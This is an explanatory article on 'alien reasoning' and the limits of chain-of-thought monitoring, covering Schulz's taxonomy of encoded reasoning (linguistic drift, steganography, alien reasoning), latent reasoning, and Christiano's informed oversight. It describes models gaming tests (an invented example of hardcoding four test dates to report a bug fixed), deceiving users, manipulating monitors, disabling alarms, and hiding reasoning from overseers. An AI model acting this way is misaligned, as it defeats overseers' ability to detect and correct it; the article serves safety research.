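# Alien reasoning: machine heuristics that people cannot translate, and what a monitor of AI reasoning could miss

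## Chains of thought and the monitors that read them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers a question or takes an action. The most advanced AI systems now work this way, and their developers use the chain of thought for safety. A monitor, which may be a person but is usually another AI system, reads it for signs that the model is cheating, lying or obeying a hostile instruction. This works only if the monitor can follow what the model wrote. Alien reasoning is useful reasoning that human experts could not follow however clearly someone explained it. If a model reasoned this way, the monitor would be unable to follow its chain of thought, even if the text recorded the reasoning accurately.

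### How a model learns to reason in text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the numerical weights of a neural network until it predicts a very large body of text, mostly written by people, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

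*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an unusually plain case of training a model to reason. Researchers had a pretrained model write 16 attempts at each question, and rewarded each attempt only for a correct final answer and for placing the reasoning between two markers. The algorithm then scored each attempt as (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where *r* is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all keep to the format, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the whole text of a right attempt more probable, whatever it contained. Over the training run, the model's average score on a single try at the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

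The researchers deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because, they argued, copying human demonstrations caps a model's performance and prevents it from exploring "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". The resulting model, R1-Zero, was much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of thought. For its successor, R1, they added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

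Training of this kind does not reward the model for explaining anything. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, compares the chain of thought to a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Training shapes both only through what they contribute to a rewarded answer. This also explains why the chain of thought can be candid. Developers penalise final outputs that show an intention to misbehave, but if they don't score the chain of thought, such an intention can still appear there.

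*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to show that a chain of thought serves the model writing it, not a human reader. A person is in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Their memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they may read the board and add one word. They would write down intermediate results, leave out any arithmetic they could finish within ten seconds, and perhaps use abbreviations only they understand, so an onlooker could easily misread the board.

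### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The whiteboard is a fair analogy for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. Input tokens enter at the bottom of a fixed stack of layers. Each layer transforms what it receives from below, also drawing on earlier tokens, and passes the result up. At the top, the network emits one token, which is added to the input, and the stack runs again from the bottom. Information moves only upwards and from earlier tokens to later ones, so a result from a high layer can reach a low layer only if the network writes it out as a token and takes it back as input.

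A silent calculation can therefore do many operations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence. If each step needs the result of the one before, and no shortcut exists, a long enough calculation must leave intermediate results in the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) states this mathematically. A fixed-depth transformer that writes no intermediate tokens can compute only what fixed-depth circuits can compute. If it writes *T* tokens first, it can match about *T* of those circuits chained together.

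Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify the limit for real models in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Their "opaque serial depth" is the longest run of elementary operations, each with at most two inputs, that can occur between readable tokens. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the upper bound is 4370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length, log₂ *T* is about 15, which gives 4,490 operations. The bound for the largest model in the family is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text raises the small model's bound by only 8 operations, whereas each token it writes allows another full pass through its layers.

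Not all neural networks have this limit. In one form of latent reasoning, a network feeds its internal state back into itself without turning it into a token, so the silent depth grows in proportion to the number of steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that, all else equal, companies prefer architectures that need the text for serial reasoning.

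Even a standard transformer can do a good deal of thinking in several thousand operations. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve what models can do without a chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Monitoring is therefore most reliable when a harmful act takes long planning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the gravest acts probably do, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company's servers unnoticed, but they say it is an open question whether this holds in general.

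### Why the text is mostly ordinary language

A model's chain of thought is in English because of its pretraining; the architecture doesn't require it. A network trained to predict human writing does best if it gives each token roughly the meaning its human writers did, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect those meanings to carry over when the model writes for its own use. This carry-over is usually called a "natural language prior". Reinforcement learning separately pushes the model towards whatever text helps it reach the right answer. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues judged this push much weaker than the influence of pretraining in current models, but warned that a large increase in reinforcement learning could make the text harder to interpret.

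Brown-Cohen and colleagues qualify the argument from pretraining in two ways. First, the argument covers the intermediate values in a computation, but not the method that produced them. If a model writes that the answer is 8 and then that the answer is 7, a reader understands both statements but does not know what changed the model's estimate. This usually does no harm, because language models also imitate the way people write out their reasons. Second, human text records more than its writers understood. A report of an experiment depends on physical law as well as on the experimenter's ideas, so a model could in principle extract from many such reports a regularity that nobody has noticed. They expect such effects to be negligible, but do not measure them.

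Reasoning models from 2025 still scored well on readability. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 on whether the user who asked the question could follow them. On hard problems that the models had solved correctly, all five reasoning models averaged above 97% of the maximum score. Because the grader was itself a language model, these scores are good evidence that the chains contained little gibberish or mixing of languages, but weaker evidence that a person could follow any unfamiliar ideas in them.

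### How a monitor catches misbehaviour

Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program that handles dates, and the model's chain of thought (invented here) contains this passage:

> The leap-year test still fails. A real fix means rewriting the calendar module. But the tests only check four dates. If I return the expected result for those four, everything passes and I can report the bug as fixed.

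A monitor that reads this can flag it, and the developer's system may then block the change, substitute a safer action or send the case to a person. Someone who saw only the finished code might miss four special cases in a long patch, and the passing tests would suggest that the code worked. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that such monitoring caught real models subverting coding tests, deceiving users and abandoning hard problems. Korbak and colleagues quote real chains of thought that include the words "Let's hack". According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one advanced AI agent usually reviews another's actions together with its reasoning text.

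The model in the example might have returned the four fixed results without writing any of this down, since doing so takes little thought. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. The serial bottleneck makes it necessary on hard tasks. The propensity lets a monitor catch additional cases, but later training could remove it. In either case, the monitor succeeds because it already has every concept in the passage, including what a test is for and why passing one this way is cheating.

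### Faithful, legible and monitorable

A chain of thought is faithful if it truly records the reasoning that produced the answer. It is legible if a given reader can follow it, and monitorable if a monitor can tell from it whether the model is misbehaving. (The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" more broadly, for how far people can tell what a system is doing from all the available evidence, its actions included.)

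A chain of thought can be legible without being faithful. For example, a model might see an exam question with a note saying that a professor favours answer B, pick B because of the note, and then write a textbook derivation of B that never mentions it. Levy and colleagues cite a series of studies in which the text left out factors that had affected the answer. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) replied that researchers overstate the problem by testing tasks on which the model does not need its chain of thought. He argued that on hard tasks the text may be faithful enough for the purposes that matter.

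A monitor can also reach the wrong verdict on reasoning it can read. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked reasoning models to find security flaws in code, and had a jury of three OpenAI models judge the analyses. The jury saw the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer. In one case the model claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program underestimate the string's length and then overrun its memory when copying it. The measuring and copying functions all stop at the same null character, so no overrun occurs, yet the jury unanimously accepted the analysis. Two human reviewers rejected it. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Li and colleagues were testing for error rather than ill intent, but a monitor looking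 for ill intent faces the same difficulty in telling a sound argument from an unsound one.

A chain of thought can be monitorable even if it is incomplete. One that omits most of a model's calculations but includes a plan to trick the user into granting access to their computer is unfaithful, but it still gives a monitor enough to act on. A chain of thought can also be monitorable when some readers can't understand it. For example, a bilingual monitor can follow reasoning in Chinese that is illegible to someone who reads only English.

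The remaining combination, faithful but not legible, is the one that matters for alien reasoning. Levy and colleagues give a small example. The Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a procedure can compute each from the ones before. If the procedure instead adds 10 to every number it writes down and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one back, its working becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Each entry stands for a quantity that the procedure computed and then used, so nothing in the list of results is false or missing, but a reader who takes the numbers at face value will misunderstand all of them. Emmons and colleagues score legibility separately from "coverage", which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A wholly illegible chain of thought can earn full marks for coverage if an expert who decodes it finds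 every step there.

The central claim of the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which they call the externalised reasoning property, has two halves: on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. The serial bottleneck supports only the first half. Some of the information a model uses must appear in the text, but they conceded that this "does not guarantee that we can understand that information". They also imagined models that give tokens completely different meanings which nobody can decode, and said this would defeat most attempts at monitoring. The safeguard they offered is the natural language prior, a tendency that training produces and that further training might weaken. The danger they described is a code, like the shifted Catalan numbers, where a reader who finds the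 key can recover the rest. But a chain of thought could also use every word in its usual meaning and still be incomprehensible to an expert, if it relied on concepts that the expert does not have.

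## Alien reasoning defined and told apart from other unreadable reasoning

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, calls this alien reasoning and treats it as one of three ways a written chain of thought can defeat a monitor. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that an AI system will probably not cause a disaster. The one Schulz sketches claims that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning in that chain of thought. The second claim would fail if the model used "encoded reasoning", Schulz's term for text that helps the model perform better although its real content is not apparent to people or to other language models.

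Schulz describes three forms of encoded reasoning. In linguistic drift, the model uses words or constructions that its readers do not know. In steganography, it hides its working in text that looks ordinary. In alien reasoning, it relies on concepts and heuristics that people do not have. Schulz compares reading alien reasoning to a layperson reading a proof in a very abstract branch of mathematics. The layperson may recognise every word, but would need much more knowledge to understand what the words mean there and how they connect, and no simple restatement would help.

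### Where the term comes from

Schulz credits the concept to AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *Towards formalizing universality*. Christiano used "Alien reasoning" as a heading near the end of the essay, more than five years before the first reasoning models appeared. He was writing about computations of any kind, not just chains of thought. He wanted to know whether a question-answering system, such as a debate with a human judge, could be better informed than any simpler computation, and looked for computations that would make this difficult. After discussing deduction and physical simulation, he wrote that many other kinds of reasoning probably work well but "would be more alien".

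Schulz, not Christiano, applied the idea to monitors that read a model's text. He also narrowed it to reasoning that stays opaque even after the best possible explanation. Christiano did not define alien reasoning as reasoning that nobody can translate, and he hoped that a good enough overseer could still learn the information such a computation contained.

Shipilov (2023) used a similar phrase, "Alien Chains of Thought", for sequences of tokens that look like nonsense to people but lead a language model to the right answer. He thought models probably learn relationships between tokens that people cannot perceive, much as dogs hear sounds that people cannot. Alien reasoning in Schulz's sense, by contrast, can look like normal prose.

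Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, later used the word more broadly in the essay *An Alien Mind*. He applies it to machine intelligence as a whole, because it comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence and people do not fully understand it. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less because reasoning now mixes with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He does not include untranslatable concepts among these reasons. A mind could be alien in his sense and still reason in plain English that anyone could follow.

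### Schulz's two questions

Schulz derives his three forms from two questions about a chain of thought that a reader does not fully understand. The first is whether the reader can tell that it contains something they don't understand. The second is whether they would understand it if the model spelled out its reasoning as clearly as possible. The answers combine as follows.

| | You would understand it once spelled out | You would not understand it even then |
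|---|---|---|
| You can tell that you are missing something | Linguistic drift | Alien reasoning |
| You cannot tell | Steganography | Alien reasoning, disguised by steganography |

The answer about noticing determines whether a monitor can detect its own failure, and the answer about spelling out determines whether a translator could help. Someone who meets an unknown notation knows they are lost, and a glossary would solve the problem. Someone who reads a text with a hidden message doesn't know they are missing anything, but would understand the message if they were shown it. Neither a glossary nor full disclosure is enough to make alien reasoning understandable.

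Schulz believes that his list is exhaustive. Each question has only two answers, so every case falls somewhere in the table, but this holds only for text that the model actually uses in its reasoning. The scheme excludes derivations that a model writes to justify an answer it has already picked. It also excludes what Arike, Subramani and Biswas (2025), in *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, call "dazzling", in which an AI manipulates the monitor into believing that its behaviour is benign, for instance with plausible justifications or sheer verbosity. Schulz built on their taxonomy and added alien reasoning to it. Their taxonomy includes an "alien language", but as a subtype of linguistic drift, and a model could use an invented language to express ordinary thoughts. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, list post-hoc rationalisation,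 encoded reasoning and internalised reasoning, and also have no separate category for concepts that people lack.

The scheme covers everything partly because it stretches the word "steganography" to include any case where a reader cannot tell that they are missing something, whatever the cause. For example, a reader could easily miss the shift in the shifted Catalan numbers, even though the procedure was not disguising anything. An alien concept in familiar words could also count as steganography if a reader confidently took the words in their usual sense. Schulz concedes that there are edge cases, such as a reader who suspects something odd but isn't sure, and that other distinctions may be more useful for other purposes.

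### Reasoning that never becomes text

Both questions apply only when there is text to read, and latent reasoning has none. Schulz calls latent reasoning "neuralese" and discusses it separately. By his definition, an architecture allows neuralese if activations can pass through some part of the network any number of times without first becoming tokens or some other discrete code. A network that writes tokens but also feeds its activations back to earlier layers would meet this definition, since tokens would no longer be the only way for information to return to those layers.

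Standard transformers also do reasoning that they don't write out. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* adapts Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure for this reasoning so that AI companies could disclose its value for their own models.

Reasoning is latent if it takes place in a model's activations instead of in text, and alien if a person could not understand it. A network might do long division entirely in its activations, and anyone who managed to translate them would recognize the method. The two could still occur together. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* raises the possibility that models which reason at length without text might drift further from human patterns of thought, because the habits they learned from human writing would no longer constrain them.

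### A test precise enough to bet on

Schulz also set up public prediction markets on each form of encoded reasoning, which required definitions that strangers could apply. The market for alien reasoning, Manifold's *By what date will encoded reasoning via alien reasoning be demonstrated*, has a stricter definition than the two questions. The chain of thought must be in normal language, "without unnecessary new notation or hidden reasoning", but human experts must be unable to follow it. The parts they can't follow must also be useful, so a case does not qualify if the model does just as well without them.

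The model must also use the text itself to reason in a way that experts cannot understand. Their failure to understand what happens within a single pass through the network is not enough. Suppose a model choosing a chess move writes "the knight move looks stronger" and plays it. Everyone understands the sentence, but nobody knows how the network's activations produced it, so the case does not meet the condition. It would meet the condition if the model wrote hundreds of such verdicts, each depending on earlier ones in a way that no expert could reconstruct, even though every sentence would still be clear on its own.

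The remaining conditions exclude laboratory demonstrations. The model must be a leading system in real use, and the behaviour must occur by default in a significant share of cases or in particular domains. The behaviour doesn't count if researchers trained the model to show it, or if it appears only when someone explicitly asks for it.

### Four hard cases

Schulz compares alien reasoning to research mathematics as a lay reader sees it. The comparison conveys what alien reasoning would be like to read, but it fails his test because other people can follow the proof, and the lay reader could too after enough study. A proof would be a real example only if the best mathematicians could not follow it either.

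A correct argument can also be too long for anyone to read. Reading a proof of ten billion elementary steps, at one step a second without sleep, would take about 317 years. Anyone with the right training could still follow any part of it. The proof is therefore not alien reasoning under the removal test, because it contains no passage that experts fail to understand and so nothing to take out. Chains of thought also have a maximum length. For Gemma 3 1B, it is about 32,000 tokens, which a person could read in an afternoon. Length is a more serious problem when a short passage needs an enormous explanation. Christiano pointed out that a comprehensible argument for a strategy may be much larger than the strategy itself.

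Private abbreviations are easier to classify. In *The Unintelligibility is Ours* (2026), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn describes giving DeepSeek V3.2, an open Chinese model, puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As its chains of thought went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces and shortened the animals' names, writing "Dg" for "dog" and "Fs" for "fish". DeepSeek had penalised long chains of thought in training, but the shortened names did not save tokens. "Dg" is two tokens while "dog" is one, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the names written out. 1a3orn concluded that the model was imitating the hurried notes of human writers rather than developing a more efficient language.

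The model defined its abbreviations before using them, so a reader could look back to find their meanings. If it had never explained them, the text would have been closer to linguistic drift, but it would not have been alien reasoning in either case. Schulz's definition of linguistic drift excludes common abbreviations. It also allows for a language that nobody can read at first but that people can translate once they have more of the model's chains of thought.

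The removal test is most needed for nonsense. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that some models write random words and meaningless phrases before giving a coherent answer. Experts can't follow this text either, but it may contain no reasoning to follow. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) calls such useless text a "spandrel", the biologists' word for a by-product of evolution. If a model happens to repeat a word during a successful attempt, training can reinforce the repetition along with the good reasoning. 1a3orn predicts that deleting spandrels would hurt performance little or not at all, while deleting a useful new language would hurt it a lot.

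A fall in performance is weaker evidence than this suggests. In a comment on the post, the researcher Jozdien expected some loss even from deleting meaningless tokens, perhaps because each one gives the network another pass in which to compute. He added that this is hard to distinguish from the effect of giving a model text slightly unlike what it would normally write. Schulz himself cites an experiment in which models benefited from meaningless filler. 1a3orn suggests that empty text might also help a model move on from an approach it is stuck on, much as a walk helps a person who has been stuck for hours.

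Replacing the unreadable passage with the same number of filler tokens, which Schulz recommends for measuring what a model can do without a written chain of thought, would improve the test. This would control for the extra computation but not for the unfamiliar text. The removal test can also miss alien reasoning that the model used. If a model can reach an answer by either an alien or a familiar method, it may switch to the familiar one when someone deletes the alien passage. Performance would then stay the same even though the model had relied on that passage before.

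### Which readers, and for how long

Whether reasoning counts as alien depends on who reads it and how much time they have. Schulz addresses his questions to "you" and refers to "human experts" in his test, but he does not say who qualifies as an expert or how long they may study. A mathematician from 1700 could not follow a modern proof in algebraic geometry at first, but perhaps could after some years with a good teacher. If "spelled out as clearly as possible" includes those years of teaching, the proof was never alien. If it means only a clear written explanation, the proof was alien until the mathematician had learned enough to follow it.

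A monitor has far less time than a student. If a company has only minutes to decide whether to block a harmful action, a concept that takes five years to learn is no more useful to it than one that nobody can learn. Schulz's test also leaves out AI monitors. He notes elsewhere that a trusted AI might understand some chains of thought that people cannot, and the safety case would then have to rely on that AI's account of them. A useful claim about alien reasoning therefore needs to specify the reader, the time allowed and the help available.

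Schulz also describes the language of alien reasoning in two ways that seem to conflict. In his forecasting definition, alien reasoning uses normal language. In another appendix, he writes that all encoded reasoning requires the model to give text new meanings, and that alien reasoning gives it "entirely new meanings" based on concepts that were absent before reinforcement learning. The two statements are compatible if normal language means familiar words and grammar, and the model uses those words for new concepts. Mathematicians do this when they call certain structures "rings" and "fields". Schulz's definition also rules out only *unnecessary* new notation, so a model could presumably coin a symbol for a concept that has no human name.

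A drawback of this interpretation is that readers can no longer tell alien reasoning from linguistic drift by looking at the text alone. When a familiar word has acquired a new meaning, it is drift if someone can explain that meaning and alien reasoning if nobody can.

The two appendices also measure novelty against different baselines. The "new meanings" passage compares the model with its earlier self, while the forecasting definition compares it with human experts. The passage describes a proposed training technique in which a frozen copy of the model, taken from before reinforcement learning, processes the earlier text. The model in training has to work from the copy's internal representations of that text, which makes it harder to use meanings that the copy would not find there. This could discourage concepts that reinforcement learning adds. It would do much less about a concept that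 the model acquired in pretraining and that people lack, such as the unnoticed regularity in experimental reports that Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagined, because the frozen copy would have that concept too. Reasoning that used the concept could still be alien by the forecasting definition.

### Four grades of untranslatability

Much of the difficulty goes away if "people cannot translate it" is divided into four grades, according to what stands in the reader's way.

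The mildest obstacle is unknown words for familiar ideas, as in linguistic drift. A glossary, or enough examples of the model's writing, will restore the meaning.

Reasoning can also be unreadable because of its length, when each step is clear but there are too many for one person to read or keep in mind. Readers can divide the work or have a computer check it, but they may end up certain that every step is valid without understanding the argument as a whole. This is a borderline case under the two questions, because a reader would understand any part of a full explanation but could never finish it.

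Some concepts have explanations that people can understand, but only after long training in other concepts. Schulz's comparison with abstract mathematics describes this grade. How much the delay matters depends on how soon the reader needs to understand the reasoning. A laboratory could train specialists over several years, but a monitor deciding whether to stop an AI agent could not wait for them.

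In the most severe grade, there is no human explanation. Christiano did not expect all good reasoning strategies to have "clean understandable arguments in their favor", and thought that the success of some would be largely an empirical fact. If such a strategy were spelled out as clearly as possible, a patient person could carry it out with pencil and paper and get the right answer without learning what the intermediate quantities stood for or why the procedure worked. Anyone who can multiply and add could work through a small neural network this way, so following a piece of reasoning has to mean more than being able to repeat its steps.

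Only this last grade fully meets the definition of alien reasoning, and it is also the hardest to establish. If experts fail to find an explanation after ten years, there may be none, or they may have needed more time. Success is more informative, because an idea that experts master after long study belongs to the grade of concepts that take long training, however alien it looked at first.

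## Christiano's requirement that an overseer know what the machine knows

Christiano's standard is that an overseer, meaning whoever judges the machine's actions, should know everything the machine knows that bears on those actions. This is different from asking whether people could follow the machine's reasoning. An overseer could meet the standard without being able to explain why the machine's method works. Seeing everything the machine saw might not be enough to meet it.

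### Informed oversight

The standard comes from a problem in reinforcement learning that Christiano called informed oversight. An agent proposes an action, an overseer scores the action, and the score is the agent's reward. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, says the score should be an "efficient estimate" of the action's true value relative to the agent, meaning that the agent cannot predict whether the score will be too high or too low. If it could, it would get more reward by looking for actions that the overseer overrates. According to the entry, the condition is hard to meet even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

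An overseer who is smarter than the agent can still lack a fact needed to judge its work. Christiano's first example was an agent that has to produce original art. If it copies a little-known painting, an overseer who has never seen that painting may reward it for originality. If there were a list of the pictures the agent looked up, the overseer could check it. But there is no such list if training has stored the painting's features in the agent's weights.

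Christiano later gave the example of an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. Its owner can watch every bit that crosses an interface but can learn almost nothing from the bits alone, and a harmless-looking sequence may cause serious trouble. Suppose the owner gives a high reward whenever there is no sign of an attack. Training then favours any action that leads the owner to conclude that no attack took place, including disabling the alarms as well as blocking attackers. An owner who sees the bits without knowing what they do will give both actions the same score.

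The agent can come to understand more than the owner because training searches for weights that produce high-scoring actions, and being able to reason about computer networks helps the agent score well. The owner can study the same training data, but nothing guarantees that the owner's methods will find everything that training found.

### Why the overseer can't just refuse

A reader of Christiano's work suggested that the overseer give a low score to any action whose rationale it does not understand, and have the agent attach an explanation to each proposal. Christiano thought this was too restrictive, because the agent could never take actions that reliably turn out well for reasons that are very hard to discover. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he described an AI that justifies its design for a particle accelerator with an argument about physics that people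 cannot understand. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them.

He also doubted that the rule was clear enough to apply. Actions cannot be sorted into "understood" and "not understood", because every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and others that it does not. Explanations from the agent would not be enough either. An overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, which the agent has no reason to volunteer. The agent may also rely on complicated patterns spread across its training data that no short explanation would reveal.

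An overseer who instead approves whatever has worked before can be misled if they cannot recognise failure. In the security example, disabling the alarms appears to have worked every time, because the owner has never found an attack afterwards. Christiano therefore looked for a condition under which the agent would have no relevant knowledge that the overseer lacked. *Towards formalizing universality* is his attempt to define that condition.

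### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

To compare what two systems know, we need a way to determine what each believes. Christiano uses the simplest method for the overseer, which he labels A, and asks it. If A answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13), that counts as believing there probably are. This method would miss the beliefs of a person who was lying or who spoke only another language, but it suits an overseer because people can only use the knowledge that an overseer puts into its answers.

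The machine may be unable or unwilling to report what it has worked out. Christiano calls the machine C, which can be any computation, and allows every reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to it. One method is to assume that C is trying to achieve something and ask what it would have to believe for its choices to make sense. Suppose a chess program gives up a pawn whenever doing so gains more than three tempi (a tempo is a lead of one move), and otherwise keeps the pawn. It acts as if a pawn is worth three tempi, even if that rule isn't written anywhere in its code.

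Another method is to examine how C's output depends on the facts. Suppose C outputs 1 when given the prime number 113,327, and would have output 0 if 113,327 had been composite. It is then natural to say C knows that 113,327 is prime. Christiano was unsure whether anyone could make this method precise, because 113,327 could not have been composite and it is unclear what C "would have" done in an impossible situation.

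A method for deciding what a program knows counts as reasonable only if the method does not do the hard work itself. For example, a program that prints "yes" in reply to every question will print "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Concluding that the program knew the theorem was true would credit it with work that mathematicians did. Christiano gave examples of reasonable methods but no general rule, and he called the lack of a rule the biggest source of informality in his definition.

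One commenter on the essay objected that behaviour does not determine beliefs. A program that keeps losing at chess might want to win and have false beliefs about the game, or it might want to lose and have true ones. The commenter had already shown that an agent's outputs do not generally reveal its preferences, even if one favours simple explanations, and thought the same was true of beliefs. If so, the person interpreting the program decides what it believes.

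Christiano gave his answer in a reply to a different commenter, who had asked whether a program that converts images has a belief about which format is better. He wrote that he was not assuming "any fact of the matter" about what a system believes. The overseer has to do at least as well as the beliefs that C has under every reasonable interpretation, so nobody needs to pick the correct one. Strange interpretations add little difficulty. Someone could interpret an adding machine as having opinions about what pleases God, but those opinions would contain no information that an overseer needed to match. C is hard to match only where it has done real work that makes its beliefs accurate.

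This reply removes the need to choose a single interpretation, but it makes the test depend more on which methods count as "reasonable". If those methods leave out the one that would reveal C's dangerous knowledge, an overseer could pass the test without having that knowledge.

### Dominance

No reasoner could be "better informed" if that meant having more accurate beliefs about everything, because learning something true can make some beliefs less accurate. For example, a forecaster who notices dark clouds might raise the estimated chance of rain from 30% to 60%. If the day stays dry, the new forecast is further from the truth than the old one.

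Christiano instead compares two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of a third. He represents each as a set of expectations, which gives a best estimate for every quantity. E₁ dominates E₂ from the viewpoint of E if the following equation holds for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ:

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

The table explains the symbols and applies them to the agent that defends a computer system.

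| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E | The expectations of the observer making the comparison | An engineer deciding whom to trust |
| E₁ | The expectations that may dominate | The overseer's beliefs |
| E₂ | The expectations that E₁ may dominate | The beliefs ascribed to the agent |
| X | A quantity that stays within fixed limits | 1 if an intruder is in the system, 0 if not |
| Φ(E₁, E₂) | Information about the two sets of expectations | "E₁ puts X at about 0.8 and E₂ puts it at about 0.3" |
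| The vertical bar | "Given that" | The engineer has just learned Φ |

The left-hand side is the engineer's own estimate of X after learning Φ. The right-hand side is what the engineer then expects the overseer's estimate to be. The engineer has just learned that the overseer's estimate is about 0.8, so both sides must be about 0.8, and the engineer must now consider an intrusion about 80% likely. An engineer who averaged the two estimates to get 0.55 would be treating the agent's 0.3 as evidence not already reflected in the overseer's estimate. In that case E₁ would not dominate E₂.

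The equation also applies when the engineer doesn't know the overseer's estimate. Suppose the engineer learns only that the agent's estimate is 0.3, and thinks the overseer is then equally likely to say 0.2 or 0.6. The right-hand side is 0.4, so the engineer's estimate must also be 0.4. The engineer can still learn from the agent's estimate, but only as a clue to the overseer's.

A property is "nice", roughly, if it is simple to define and someone could confirm it by checking finitely many of the expectations to limited precision. For example, "E₁[X] is between 0.79 and 0.81" is nice, but "E₁[X] is exactly 0.8" is not. (Formally, Φ must be open in the product topology, with each set of expectations viewed as an infinite table of numbers.) Christiano wanted such a condition because X might depend on the predictions themselves. If X is 1 exactly when E₁[X] is below 0.5, any prediction E₁ makes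 will be wrong.

The equation must hold for every X and every nice Φ, so the observer must keep trusting E₁ whatever it learns about the two sets of beliefs. An observer may trust two programs differently even when their outputs are identical. For example, if one program calculates a correct number and another prints the same number because it contains it as a lucky guess, an observer who knows this can reasonably trust only the first.

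### Facts that only the observer knows

The equation fails if the observer has information that E₁ lacks. Suppose the observer has tossed a coin and seen heads, and X is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The left-hand side is 1. E₁ lacks this information, so its estimate, and therefore the right-hand side, is 0.5. E₁ therefore fails to dominate even a very ignorant E₂ because of a coin toss that has nothing to do with either of them.

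A commenter who noticed the problem proposed the weaker condition that, once the observer knows E₁'s estimate of X, learning more about E₁ and E₂ should not change the observer's own estimate. This resolves the coin example, because the observer's estimate stays at 1 throughout.

Christiano replied with a case in which the weaker condition fails too. In a concrete version, two sealed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1. Only one box counts, and X is the number in it. E₁ knows what both boxes contain but thinks each is equally likely to count. The observer knows that the second box counts but doesn't know what either contains. If E₁'s estimate of X is 0.5, the observer can work out that the boxes contain different numbers, but not which number is in the second, and so also estimates 0.5. If the observer then learns that E₁ is certain the second box contains a 1, the observer's estimate rises to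 1. Learning more about E₁ has changed the observer's estimate, even though the only fact E₁ lacked was one the observer already knew.

Christiano accepted that his definition requires E₁ to know every particular fact that E knows, and said he would like to relax this. The same overseer can meet the definition from one person's viewpoint but not from another's. For example, Google's engineers might justifiably believe that their AI serves a user well, while that user, who has different beliefs, disagrees. Christiano didn't think this was necessarily a big problem, because it is true of any product that engineers build for other people.

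Christiano was less comfortable with overseers whose human members see only short, simple inputs, a restriction meant to protect them from manipulation. These people cannot use everything they know, so the overseer can meet the requirement only from the viewpoint of someone who knows less than they do. A commenter asked why anyone should trust that viewpoint. Christiano answered that if someone who knows little chemistry would expect an AI to do well, someone who knows more should be fairly reassured. The AI might still cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have foreseen. He conceded that having to argue this way felt like a symptom of a deficient definition.

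### Trust and truth

Dominance is defined in terms of what an observer trusts, which may differ from what is true. Christiano defended this choice by pointing out that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen. A method that removes their reason to expect it has dealt with the problem that worried them, even though something bad may still happen.

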